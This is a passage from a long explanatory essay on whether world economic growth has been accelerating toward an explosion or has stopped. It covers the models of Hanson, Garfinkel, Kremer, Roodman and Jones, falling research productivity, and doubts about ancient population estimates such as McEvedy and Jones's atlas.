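In the preferred version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 240 when farming replaced hunting and by a factor of about 150 when industry replaced farming. Hanson also compares hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth under hunting was about 150 times faster. If the next change is like one of these three, the doubling time will shrink from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a growth mode within a century.

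He also worked out a scenario in which the change first becomes noticeable in 2041 and output grows by a larger factor within six years than in the previous two million. He mentions computers that replace most human labor as one possible cause, and he expects such growth to hit physical limits within a few decades at most.

The estimate in weeks looks precise only because the three factors happen to be similar, and one of them compares economies with brains. The plain sum fits almost as well, but its unnamed mode makes the most recent changes smaller, which widens the range for the next doubling time to between 0.05 and 4 years. Doubling every four years would be fast, but it would not transform the world within months.

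The predicted dates for the next change vary even more. If the industrial era lasts for as much growth as the hunting or farming era did, the preferred version puts the change in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed. Using the growth of brains as the guide gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

### Garfinkel's single transition

In an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel contrasts two accounts of the industrial revolution. In the single-curve account, the same forces drove growth from the start of farming to the twentieth century. In the one he favors, the way growth works changed within a few centuries. Some barrier fell or some new feedback began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one. He calls this a phase transition and admits that the account is vague and inelegant. It does not require constant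 growth rates, and he thinks growth in each earlier era was most likely irregular, with a rough ceiling on how fast it could go.

Garfinkel's main reason for thinking that growth rose in separate steps is that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown by different means. For much of the foraging era, human evolution may have been the main source of growth, and people who keep moving camp cannot accumulate equipment and animals as farmers can. Industrial economies have organized research and, above all, fossil fuels. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much energy each person could use. Education, finance, law and attitudes to commerce changed too, and Garfinkel believes they did so over roughly the same few centuries.

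The fact that industry began in Britain also fits poorly with the view that population drives growth. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, which was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people, is thought to have made negligible technological progress in the same period. This doesn't refute Kremer's model, which applies only to the world as a whole. But the model doesn't help explain why Britain was first, which is what most economic historians of the period want to explain.

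Differences between countries today also support this view. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, so bad institutions can hold growth down whatever the size of the population. Garfinkel suggests that such barriers could once have affected every country.

He also explains why the usual regressions do not count against his view. If an economy doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2 percent a year, fitting the superexponential equation to its whole history gives a B clearly above zero, although there was only one jump. A positive B over the full record therefore mainly shows that growth rose and stayed higher, which both accounts predict.

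### When growth began in England

England is a good place to look for a transition because its records of wages and population go back to the Middle Ages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) used these records in *When Did Growth Begin?* to estimate productivity from 1250 to the 1860s. Productivity here means how much people produce from a given amount of land and labor, and the fuller versions of the estimate also include capital.

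Nobody measured productivity at the time, so the three economists inferred it from wages and population, using Malthus's point that crowding on the land lowers wages. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × labor

A plague moves the economy along this line, since fewer workers earn higher wages. A rise in productivity shifts the whole line up. To find the slope α, they assumed that the Black Death was the main cause of changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s. This gave a slope of 0.70, meaning that a 10 percent fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 7 percent. They attributed wage changes that the line does not explain to productivity, apart from short-lived swings and errors in the data.

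The pattern is visible even without the statistics. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. In 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not risen, since otherwise the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above what the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict, and they stayed above it.

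Bouscasse and his colleagues estimated growth with three versions of a model, each more detailed than the last. They let the average growth rate change once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800, and again in 1810. The most likely date for the earlier change is 1600, although the simplest version gives a 27 percent chance that it came after 1680.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
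|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adding capital and population feedback | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also letting land become less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

(Average productivity growth per decade.)

The last step shrinks from 19 to 5 percent because the versions treat land differently. England's population grew very fast after 1760, yet wages rose. If land had mattered as much as before, only an enormous gain in productivity could have prevented wages from falling. In the most detailed version, which the three economists prefer, the importance of land falls by about half between 1760 and 1860 as coal replaces energy from fields and forests. Coal supplied 84 petajoules of energy in England and Wales in 1700 and 1,689 in 1850. With land less of a limit, a modest gain in productivity is enough to explain the rise in wages.

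The estimated growth rates also changed between versions of the work, but the 1600 date did not. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4 percent a decade between 1600 and 1810. A March 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3 percent and then 6 percent. Their 2025 article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics gave 2 percent after 1600.

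Productivity in England did not grow for 350 years and then began a sustained rise, which fits a transition. The declining role of land also supports Garfinkel's view that the economy changed in kind. However, the transition was slow. Productivity began to grow about two centuries before steam power mattered much, so a single jump around 1800 does not fit the English data.

The results are less useful for telling whether growth rose in steps or gradually. The method allows only constant average rates with breaks between them, and it fixes the second break in advance, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as steps. Within the supposedly constant middle period, the simplest version shows growth of 3.2 percent a decade up to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent after that.

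The results also don't rule out the very slow early growth that Kremer describes. His world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, and the English estimate for that era could be off by 1 percent or more. Over a few centuries, very slow acceleration is nearly impossible to distinguish from no growth.

Other economic historians also get different results for the same country. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in income per person from 1270 onward. Gregory Clark's series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the gap between their series and his to an error in an earlier version of his figures.

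### The dispute over extra parameters

Christiano objects that the step model has more parameters. Hanson's preferred version has eight, and a plain superexponential curve has three. Even someone who starts out thinking steps and a curve equally likely has to spread the probability of steps over many possible dates and sizes. Comparing only the best set of steps with the best curve ignores this and favors the steps unfairly.

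In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano reports that he also fitted spliced curves to histories from random growth models that had no steps, and that joining two unrelated curves still gave good-looking fits. He had in mind Garfinkel's regional evidence from radiocarbon dating, in which growth spurts come at different times in different places. Christiano gives no figures for this exercise, but anyone who chooses the date of a break after seeing the data will usually find a convincing one.

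He also objected that constant growth rates fit the data after 1500 poorly. Hanson's formula can accommodate this, but only because it has an extra parameter that spreads the change over centuries. Garfinkel instead sees no reason why growth during a transition should look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, where new methods spread unevenly. World population figures are still partly guesses for most of this period, and the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World probably caused a separate surge. Garfinkel's account is hard to refute, which is also its weakness, because a transition that can have any shape and last several centuries is compatible with nearly any record.

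Christiano also thought that Garfinkel's long list of changes made a jump less likely. If seven separate things affect growth and each varies on its own schedule, their combined effect should change smoothly, so Garfinkel needs to explain why they all changed at once. Garfinkel replied that they apparently did change together, whatever the reason, and that one may have led to another.

Garfinkel gave as an example the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labor-saving machines. Trade and manufacturing also supported literacy, which helped with invention. Garfinkel admitted that such causal chains are never entirely satisfying, but he was also dissatisfied with a larger population as the underlying cause. Christiano was willing to accept a real break at the change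 from foraging to farming, since the food people grow can come to exceed the food they find.

China was the hardest case for both of them. In the figures Christiano used, its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. He took this as a sign that China was accelerating too and would probably have industrialized soon after Europe. Garfinkel attributed the surge largely to new crops and expanding markets. He cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter, which suggests that the population grew without an increase in innovation. Christiano accepted that this growth was probably a blip. He still thought it likely that China would have been innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years, and he considered such a delay noise on a scale of ten millennia.

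That reply shows how much the disagreement depends on the timescale. A 500-year delay is compatible with a single curve through ten thousand years, but it is longer than the period that economic historians of industrialization study. Garfinkel considers the two accounts at least comparably plausible, given how poor the data are.

### What the errors around a curve reveal

Roodman tested whether the revolutions could be chance deviations from one curve. He fitted his model, which includes random shocks, to world output from 10,000 BCE to 1700, then compared its predictions with the estimate for 1820. Output that year was surprisingly high. If the model were right, a result at least that extreme would occur about one time in ten (a p-value of about 0.1). Roodman concluded that the steps are not just noise, at least within his model, and that growth "may be best seen as episodic".

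Roodman conceded more than this number justifies. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject a model, and he was testing a date already widely considered exceptional. When he fitted the model to the full record, most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

The order of a model's errors can reveal more than the size of any one of them. Every model of noisy data has errors, and any model fits if its errors are unrestricted. If a curve has the right shape, the errors should fall on either side of it in no particular order. Long runs on one side are a sign that something is missing from the model. Roodman's example is an S-shaped curve that levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps growing, so every later figure lies above the curve.

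A superexponential curve with a positive B can fit Garfinkel's imaginary economy, which jumps from no growth to 2 percent, but the errors will follow a pattern. Just after the jump, when the economy is still small, it grows faster than the curve predicts. Later, when the economy is large, the curve predicts ever faster growth, but the economy still grows at 2 percent. Roodman considered Garfinkel's dismissal of Kremer's regressions too sweeping because Kremer had checked whether his errors were independent of each other.

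Roodman's results show a similar pattern. Output in 1820 was higher than his model predicted, and recent growth has been lower. A step in the nineteenth century followed by steady growth would produce this pattern, though falling birth rates could explain the recent shortfall without a step.

Hanson's model has the same problem. He reports that its main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the data stay on one side of the curve for long periods. He also never states how the errors should behave, so we cannot calculate how unlikely they are. His average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the hyperbola, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

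Christiano sees a related flaw in Roodman's model, which treats shocks as independent. Whichever view is right, a period of stagnation is more likely to follow another than to follow a boom, because bad institutions and bad climates persist. The model therefore understates how far, and for how long, history can depart from its curve. Accounting for this persistence would make the steps easier to explain as noise and any date for a future explosion less certain.

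### Steps and further acceleration

Growth may still accelerate further even if a single curve does not describe its history. In the preferred version of Hanson's model, output grew by about 8.9 doublings under hunting before the growth rate rose by 7.9 doublings, and by about 7.6 doublings under farming before the rate rose by 7.2. For each doubling of output, the growth rate therefore rose by about 0.9 doublings, which corresponds to a scale effect of B ≈ 0.9. This is close to Kremer's hyperbola, so the growth rate rises with output by nearly the same amount on average in both models, although it rises in steps in Hanson's and smoothly in Kremer's.

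If the series of growth modes continued indefinitely, the modelled economy would also reach infinite size at a finite date, as Roodman pointed out. Suppose each mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. After a mode that doubles every two weeks, the next would double in a little over two hours and last less than a day, and the one after that would last a few minutes. All the modes after the two-week one would together last about a day. Hanson projects only one more mode because he expects physical limits to intervene, although his equation allows for more.

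Whether to expect even one more step depends on what caused the earlier ones. Taken literally, Hanson's sum means that the seeds of farming and industry already existed two million years ago and only needed time to grow, which Roodman finds hard to justify. Hanson offers a better explanation, that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. If so, economic size is a common cause of the steps, and further growth makes another step more likely.

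If the causes were particular to each transition, the past is a poorer guide to the future. Causes such as Britain's coal and the arrival of American crops in the Old World will not recur, and two transitions are a very small sample. Garfinkel nevertheless thinks that someone who was certain of the step model, and knew only that growth had jumped twice, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. That is lower than the single curve implies. Roodman, who built the more explosive model, gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

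## The view that the acceleration has ended

Growth may have accelerated for ten thousand years and then stopped accelerating. People who hold this view can accept most of what defenders of the single curve believe about the past, including Kremer's explanation of it. The two groups disagree about the last sixty years, in which population growth has fallen and world output growth has not sped up. If the feedback behind the long acceleration has stopped, recent growth is a better guide to this century than growth in any earlier period.

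### Population since the 1960s

The change is clearest in population. As long as population follows a hyperbola, its growth rate in every year implies the same singularity date. Between 1963 and 2023, the implied date moved almost 130 years later. Growth of 2.3 percent in 1963 implied a singularity around 2006, average growth of 1.7 percent between 1974 and 1987 implied one around 2039, and growth of 0.9 percent in 2023 implies one in 2134.

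The cause is a fall in births. In the early 1950s women had almost five children on average, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the average at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady in the long run. World population is still rising mainly because past growth left many young adults, who are now having children. This effect accounts for 79 percent of the increase the United Nations expects by 2054.

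In the same projections, population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth averages a little under 0.4 percent a year until the peak. UN demographers give an 80 percent chance that the peak comes this century, up from about 30 percent in their estimate a decade earlier. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports a current estimate of about 8.3 billion people and no change in the projected peak.

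Two US-based economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, expect an earlier and lower population peak. Their August 2026 study, summarized in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), estimates that world fertility may fall below replacement for the first time in 2026 and that population will peak at 9 billion in 2056. The two projected peaks differ by more than a billion people and almost three decades, so neither projection deserves much trust in its details, but neither shows a return to accelerating growth.

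The study's figures also imply that income explains only part of the fall in births. Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once they are rich. But women in Mexico now have 1.51 children on average, fewer than the 1.57 of non-Hispanic white women in the United States, although Mexican income per person is only about 28 percent of the American level. In Thailand the average is 0.87. These figures come from a Russian news summary of the study, pln-pskov.ru's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, which adds that fertility has a downward long-run trend in 219 of the 236 countries examined, with no sign of an end in any of them. Falling births in countries that are not yet rich count against the single curve more than Kremer's version does, because in his version poor countries would keep turning extra output into extra people until they became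 rich.

### World output and the frontier

World output did not keep accelerating once population growth stopped accelerating, and its growth since 2000 has fallen well short of Roodman's curve. Roodman ranks each observation within the range his model predicts for it, and the rank falls at every step from 1960 onward. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis of world output estimates up to 2013, finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years.

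Some of the fast growth of the last century also came from countries catching up with the frontier, meaning the economies with the highest productivity of their time. Countries behind the frontier can grow by copying richer ones, and they often grow much faster for a few decades, as Japan did until it had caught up. Frontier economies cannot grow this way, so once most countries have caught up, world income per person can grow only as fast as income at the frontier.

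The United States has been at or near the frontier for much of its history, and its income per person has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, doubling every 41 years. Growth in total output has slowed along with population growth. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total growth fell from about 4.6 percent a year in the 1820s to 2.4 percent in the 2010s, while the economy became much larger.

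This is the basis of what Roodman calls the inside view, a forecast from the details of the present case. Even in the high variant of the 2019 UN projections, world population growth slows to 0.7 percent a year by 2100. Adding 1.7 percent annual growth in income per person gives about 2.4 percent, so on this view world economic growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less.

The American record is less useful for dating the end of the acceleration. Frontier income has grown steadily for two centuries, but world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. World output could keep accelerating until then because population grew faster and more countries began to industrialize.

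### Jones's model of growth without the feedback

Jones's semi-endogenous model keeps Kremer's links from people to ideas and from ideas to output. It drops the link from output back to people, so birth rates no longer respond to output.

Let A again be the level of technology, R the number of researchers and θ a constant for how productive they are. As in Kremer's extended version,

yearly addition to A = θ × R × A^φ

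with φ below 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R / A^(1−φ)

The denominator rises as technology improves. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of technology therefore falls over time. To keep it constant, R has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), which means 1 − φ times as fast as A itself. If n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, then in the long run

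growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ)

In the simplest version, output per person rises in line with A. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5, by 1 percent when φ is 0, and by only about a third of 1 percent when φ is −2.1, the value that American research data imply.

So steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and accelerating growth requires it to grow ever faster. For most of history, rising output could make this possible by feeding more people. Today, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while the share of people in research rises, and that share cannot pass 100 percent.

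If φ is as low as −2.1, technological growth would slow sharply once the number of researchers stopped growing. If technology now grows by 1.7 percent a year and the number of researchers stayed fixed from today, the next doubling would take about 144 years instead of 41, and the one after that more than 1,200. If the number of researchers shrank by 1 percent a year, technology would never double again. It would level off about 80 percent above its present level, because the total amount of future research would be finite. A shrinking world population makes that case less hypothetical than it once seemed, although the share of people in research could rise for a long time and delay it.

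### The falling productivity of research

In models where φ equals 1, as in Kremer's simple version, a constant number of researchers is enough for exponential growth, and more researchers mean faster growth. Jones pointed out in 1995 that this did not fit the United States, which had many more researchers than before but was growing no faster.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how large the discrepancy is. They start from an identity:

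economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

For the whole American economy, they measure research productivity as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain, divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing spending on intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films, by the earnings of college-educated men. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year, which halves it about every 14 years.

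The fall in research productivity might appear only in aggregate data. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product may have as many researchers as before, and each researcher may be as productive as ever. Several economists proposed models of this kind in the late 1990s. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for almost half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year. It fell by about 5 percent a year in raising the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of sampled firms, though the firm data are of lower quality.

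Most of the factor of 41, a factor of 23, follows from how productivity is defined. Research effort rose 23-fold, so productivity would have fallen by that much even if growth had stayed the same. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The measure also counts a 2 percent improvement as one unit of ideas, whether the technology is primitive or advanced. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary, the writer asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

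*Draft for comment*, an essay on the study for readers outside economics, argues that harder ideas alone do not imply stagnation. The figures support this, since chips improved at a steady rate throughout because companies kept hiring researchers. But the growth of the last ninety years depended on research effort growing by 4.3 percent a year, several times the present rate of population growth. If the American population grows by 0.7 percent a year, the share of people in research would have to double about every 19 years to sustain this. A share that starts at 1 percent would reach 100 percent in under 130 years.

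Research productivity might fall less steeply if research effort grew more slowly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have dropped so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so much. This fits Jones's model, in which each advance makes the next one harder, so one cannot simply project the 5 percent annual decline forward.

### The year the singularity was canceled

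The best-known popular version of this view is an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). Alexander based it on conversations with Christiano and labeled it very speculative. Its main chart shows how long world output took to double at different dates. On the chart's scales, the doubling times fall along a nearly straight line until around 1960, when they stop falling. Extending that line implies infinite output in the early twenty-first century.

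Alexander argues that the acceleration ended because families in the twentieth century began to have fewer children than they could support, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Machines partly made up for the missing population, since one person with a tractor can do the work of many, but they didn't replace the missing inventors, so growth continued without accelerating. He adds that the leading countries now turn a growing share of their people into researchers while the easy discoveries run out, so he doesn't expect technology to track population exactly.

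He thinks the cancellation may not be permanent. If machines could do research, money could again buy researchers, and growth could accelerate until something else limited it.

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because its horizontal axis shows the years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. This stretches out the most recent decades, and only a hyperbola that ends in 2020 appears as a straight line. A hyperbola that ends in 2050 has a doubling time of 45 years in 1960, 25 years in 2000 and 17.5 years in 2015. On Alexander's axis it would seem to flatten out at about 15 years, even though its growth still followed the same curve. Flattening alone doesn't show a break. A rise in doubling times would show one, because doubling times never rise on an accelerating curve, whatever the axis. AI Impacts avoids the problem by plotting doubling times against the size of the world economy instead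 of the date, and the reversal still appears.

Alexander also argues that income per person was heading for infinity until 1960. He calls his chart of this sketchy because it leaves out all the periods in which income fell. The claim also fits poorly with US data, which show that income per person had already been growing at a steady rate for 140 years by then. His argument is most convincing for total population and for total output, which before the industrial era grew mostly because population grew.

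AI Impacts is more cautious about the cause, saying the historical record leaves it unclear whether growth sped up because there were more people or because the economy was larger, since the two rose together for most of history. If population was the cause, a profound slowdown is likely. AI Impacts adds that population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, so the feedback between population and growth would have reached a limit even if birth rates had stayed high.

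### Roodman's reply

Roodman accepts that growth has been slow since 1960 but doubts that Jones's model explains steady growth at the frontier, because American population growth fell by three-quarters while income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

The figures on research effort partly resolve his objection. In Jones's model the number of researchers drives growth, and from the 1930s on that number grew by 4.3 percent a year, while population grew far more slowly. A rising share of researchers can therefore explain why income kept growing, but not why growth stayed so close to 1.7 percent. For that, the increase in research must have offset the slower growth of population almost exactly. The figures of Bloom and colleagues also do not cover the century before 1930. If this account is right, the steadiness of growth is something of a coincidence and should end when the share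 of researchers stops rising.

In Roodman's model, growth can still accelerate when research productivity falls. Output equals technology multiplied by a combination of the other inputs (labor, capital and skills). With technology unchanged, doubling all of those inputs multiplies output by 2^0.9. The exponent is slightly below 1 because natural resources are fixed. People reinvest output in every input, including technology, so over time technology grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1−φ)) each time the other inputs double. With φ at −3, Roodman's conversion of the American estimates, technology improves by only 19 percent. But the two effects together multiply output by 2^(0.9 + 0.25), or about 2.2. Because output more than doubles when the other inputs double, there is more to reinvest per unit of input, and growth speeds up.

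This holds only if output can increase all three of the other inputs (labor, capital and skills), and falling birth rates suggest that it no longer increases labor. In Roodman's example, each of the three contributes 0.3 to the exponent. The table shows the sum of the two exponents when fewer inputs grow with output, leaving aside some small cross-effects in his version. Growth accelerates by itself only when the sum is above 1.

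| Inputs that grow with output, besides technology | φ = −0.5 | φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, capital and skills | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Capital and skills | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Capital only | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The first column uses Roodman's illustrative value of φ, and the second uses his conversion of the American data. With all three inputs, growth accelerates at both values. With labor excluded, it still accelerates at −0.5 but not at −3. The last row applies if skills are also limited, because people have to hold them and each person can learn only so much. In that case, growth doesn't accelerate at either value.

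In this model, therefore, neither the fall in births nor the falling productivity of research would end the acceleration alone, but together they can. The strength of the case depends on φ. The value near −3 comes from one country over about 85 years. Roodman's long-run estimate of about 0.2, which assumes the single curve, would allow acceleration in every row. If φ were that high today, and capital and skills still grew with output, growth should have sped up in the last sixty years even without more births. It has not, which is evidence for the lower value, though sixty years is a short record compared with the ten millennia the curve covers.

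The same model also barely registers a change of mechanism. When Roodman fits his equation to world population since 10,000 BCE, the recent slowdown only delays the median date of the explosion to 2175, with a standard error of about 48 years. Both population projections show the world's population shrinking by then. The equation has no term for parents choosing smaller families, so it treats the fall in births as a series of negative random shocks to a process that is still accelerating.

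Alexander's exception also fits the table. If machines could replace workers and their skills, including those of researchers, capital would contribute the 0.6 that now comes from labor and skills. With φ at −3, the sum would return to 1.15, and growth could accelerate again even while the population shrank.

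## Whether the ancient figures are good enough

Most countries began taking modern censuses only in the nineteenth century, and many of the figures for the ancient world are guesses. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman used many of the same figures, so a mistake in one old reference book can affect both the case for a single curve and the case for separate steps.

### Where the numbers come from

For years before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman use figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE comes from multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometers by an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometer.

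Hanson called Deevey's figures "forty year old speculations" and chose newer ones, but Roodman doubts that the newer ones are better. One of them, half a million people between a million and 500,000 BCE, comes from a 1984 article that seems to contain an error, since the area and density it gives imply 9.65 million people. The other, 20,000 people in two million BCE, rests on genetic evidence about only the group from which people today descend, and many other humans may have been alive at the time. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody has clearly improved on them.

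Roodman's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Kremer also relied on it for figures up to 1900. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE. He writes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that, as far as he could tell, they all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

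Seven of the 36 observations in Roodman's preferred series fall in that period. The population figures from 4000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals, then 100 million in 500 BCE. Each is about twice the one before, so they may come from a rule of thumb. This matters little for Kremer's regression, which hardly depends on data that old, but it leaves very little evidence for extending his curve back to the first farmers.

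The income figures come mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for some later dates. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 a year in 1990 dollars, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Roodman also assumes that income rose in step with population between the dates Maddison covers. In Roodman's series, world output grows 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, while population grows 42-fold and income per person only 17 percent. The growth in ancient output therefore almost entirely reflects population growth, so the output figures provide almost no independent evidence.

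De Long, whose output series Hanson used, filled in the missing incomes with a Malthusian argument. If food limits population, people should multiply faster when they are better off. In data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, De Long found that each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates to estimate incomes as far back as one million BCE.

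Roodman objects that De Long took the relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits and applied it to a period when those limits still held. Maddison later published estimates for some of the same dates, and they differ from De Long's.

| Year | De Long's method | Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | $512 | $566 |

(World income per person in 1990 dollars.)

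In De Long's estimates, income per person rises by 22 percent over the first thousand years CE, while in Maddison's it falls slightly. De Long's method also counts any acceleration in population twice, because faster population growth raises estimated income per person, and output is population multiplied by income per person.

### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had little data to work with: "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, collects similar admissions from their country entries. McEvedy and Jones found almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and no basis for a calculation for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century. For Burma they had a publication based on a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from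 1871 on, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE.

Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, worked out from the atlas's text and numbers how they estimated populations. Sometimes they worked backward from the first census. They also gave countries that seemed alike the same growth rate, or judged how many people a certain kind of economy could support. In the atlas, Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900, Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800, and in 35 percent of countries the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000.

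McEvedy and Jones wanted world population to follow a smooth path. They defended their total for the year 1, which is 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000, by saying it fits better on an "exponentially rising curve". The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this reasoning "an example of a dangerous circularity". Anyone who fits a growth curve to that total will partly get back the curve that McEvedy and Jones had in mind.

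The direction of this bias is unclear. In exponential growth, the growth rate does not rise as the economy gets larger, so figures chosen to fit an exponential should hide acceleration. But the choice also produced a low total for the year 1, which makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

Circularity also affects the theory. In an interview with the Long Now Foundation, Guinnane said that economists use the atlas's populations to measure how developed an economy was, but McEvedy and Jones often guessed those populations from their view of the economy, so the statistics only reproduce their assumptions. Kremer's model also treats population as a sign of technology. If McEvedy and Jones assigned more people to societies they considered advanced, some of the match between population and technology was built into the data.

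Several sources that agree on ancient populations may provide little more information than one, because they borrow from one another. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but also that their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals match earlier ones largely by construction. Maddison then took many of his population figures before 1500 from them, changing only 23 percent of their country figures for the year 1000. HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, cites both sources for premodern populations, along with a third book that seems to copy a fourth author.

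Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who compare countries, and some of his objections matter less for world totals. For example, McEvedy and Jones rounded their figures, which can distort estimates of growth in a small country. Their figures for Portugal imply that its population grew by 39 percent in the fifteenth century, but rounding alone means the increase could have been anywhere from 19 to 58 percent. For a world total of 168 million, rounding to the nearest five million causes an error of less than 2 percent.

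Another problem affects Ashraf and Galor's test of Malthus's claim about technology and population. The atlas often gives one figure for a whole region, so Ashraf and Galor estimated the population of each modern country by assuming that people were spread evenly across the region. They did this for three-quarters of their countries in the Western Hemisphere. When Guinnane left out every country whose figure was estimated this way, the main result remained statistically significant but changed dramatically in size. This makes the study weaker support for the Malthusian half of Kremer's model, though it doesn't affect the world population series.

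The atlas's figures for England can be checked against better evidence, which gives some idea of how large the atlas's errors are. Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed England's population back to 1541 from births, deaths and estimated migration.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

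(Yearly population growth in England and Wales.)

The atlas doesn't show the decline of the late seventeenth century, but over the whole 150 years both sources give average growth of about 0.23 percent a year. In this case, at least, McEvedy and Jones got the long-run average right despite getting the timing wrong. However, they had much better evidence for England in 1600 than for the world in the year 1.

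Kremer's comparison of isolated regions can tolerate larger errors in the population figures than his regression can. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later research narrowed the range only to 1.2 to 6.1 million. But in Kremer's figures for 1500, the Old World was about 14 times as densely populated as the Americas, and the Americas about 14 times as densely populated as Australia, so a fivefold error in any one of these densities would not change their order.

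### How much depends on the year 1

The estimate for the year 1 matters a great deal to whether growth was already accelerating before 1500. Roodman's table gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. The average growth rate is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the number of years:

ln(168/4) / 10,000 = 0.037 percent a year before the year 1

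ln(438/168) / 1,499 = 0.064 percent a year after it

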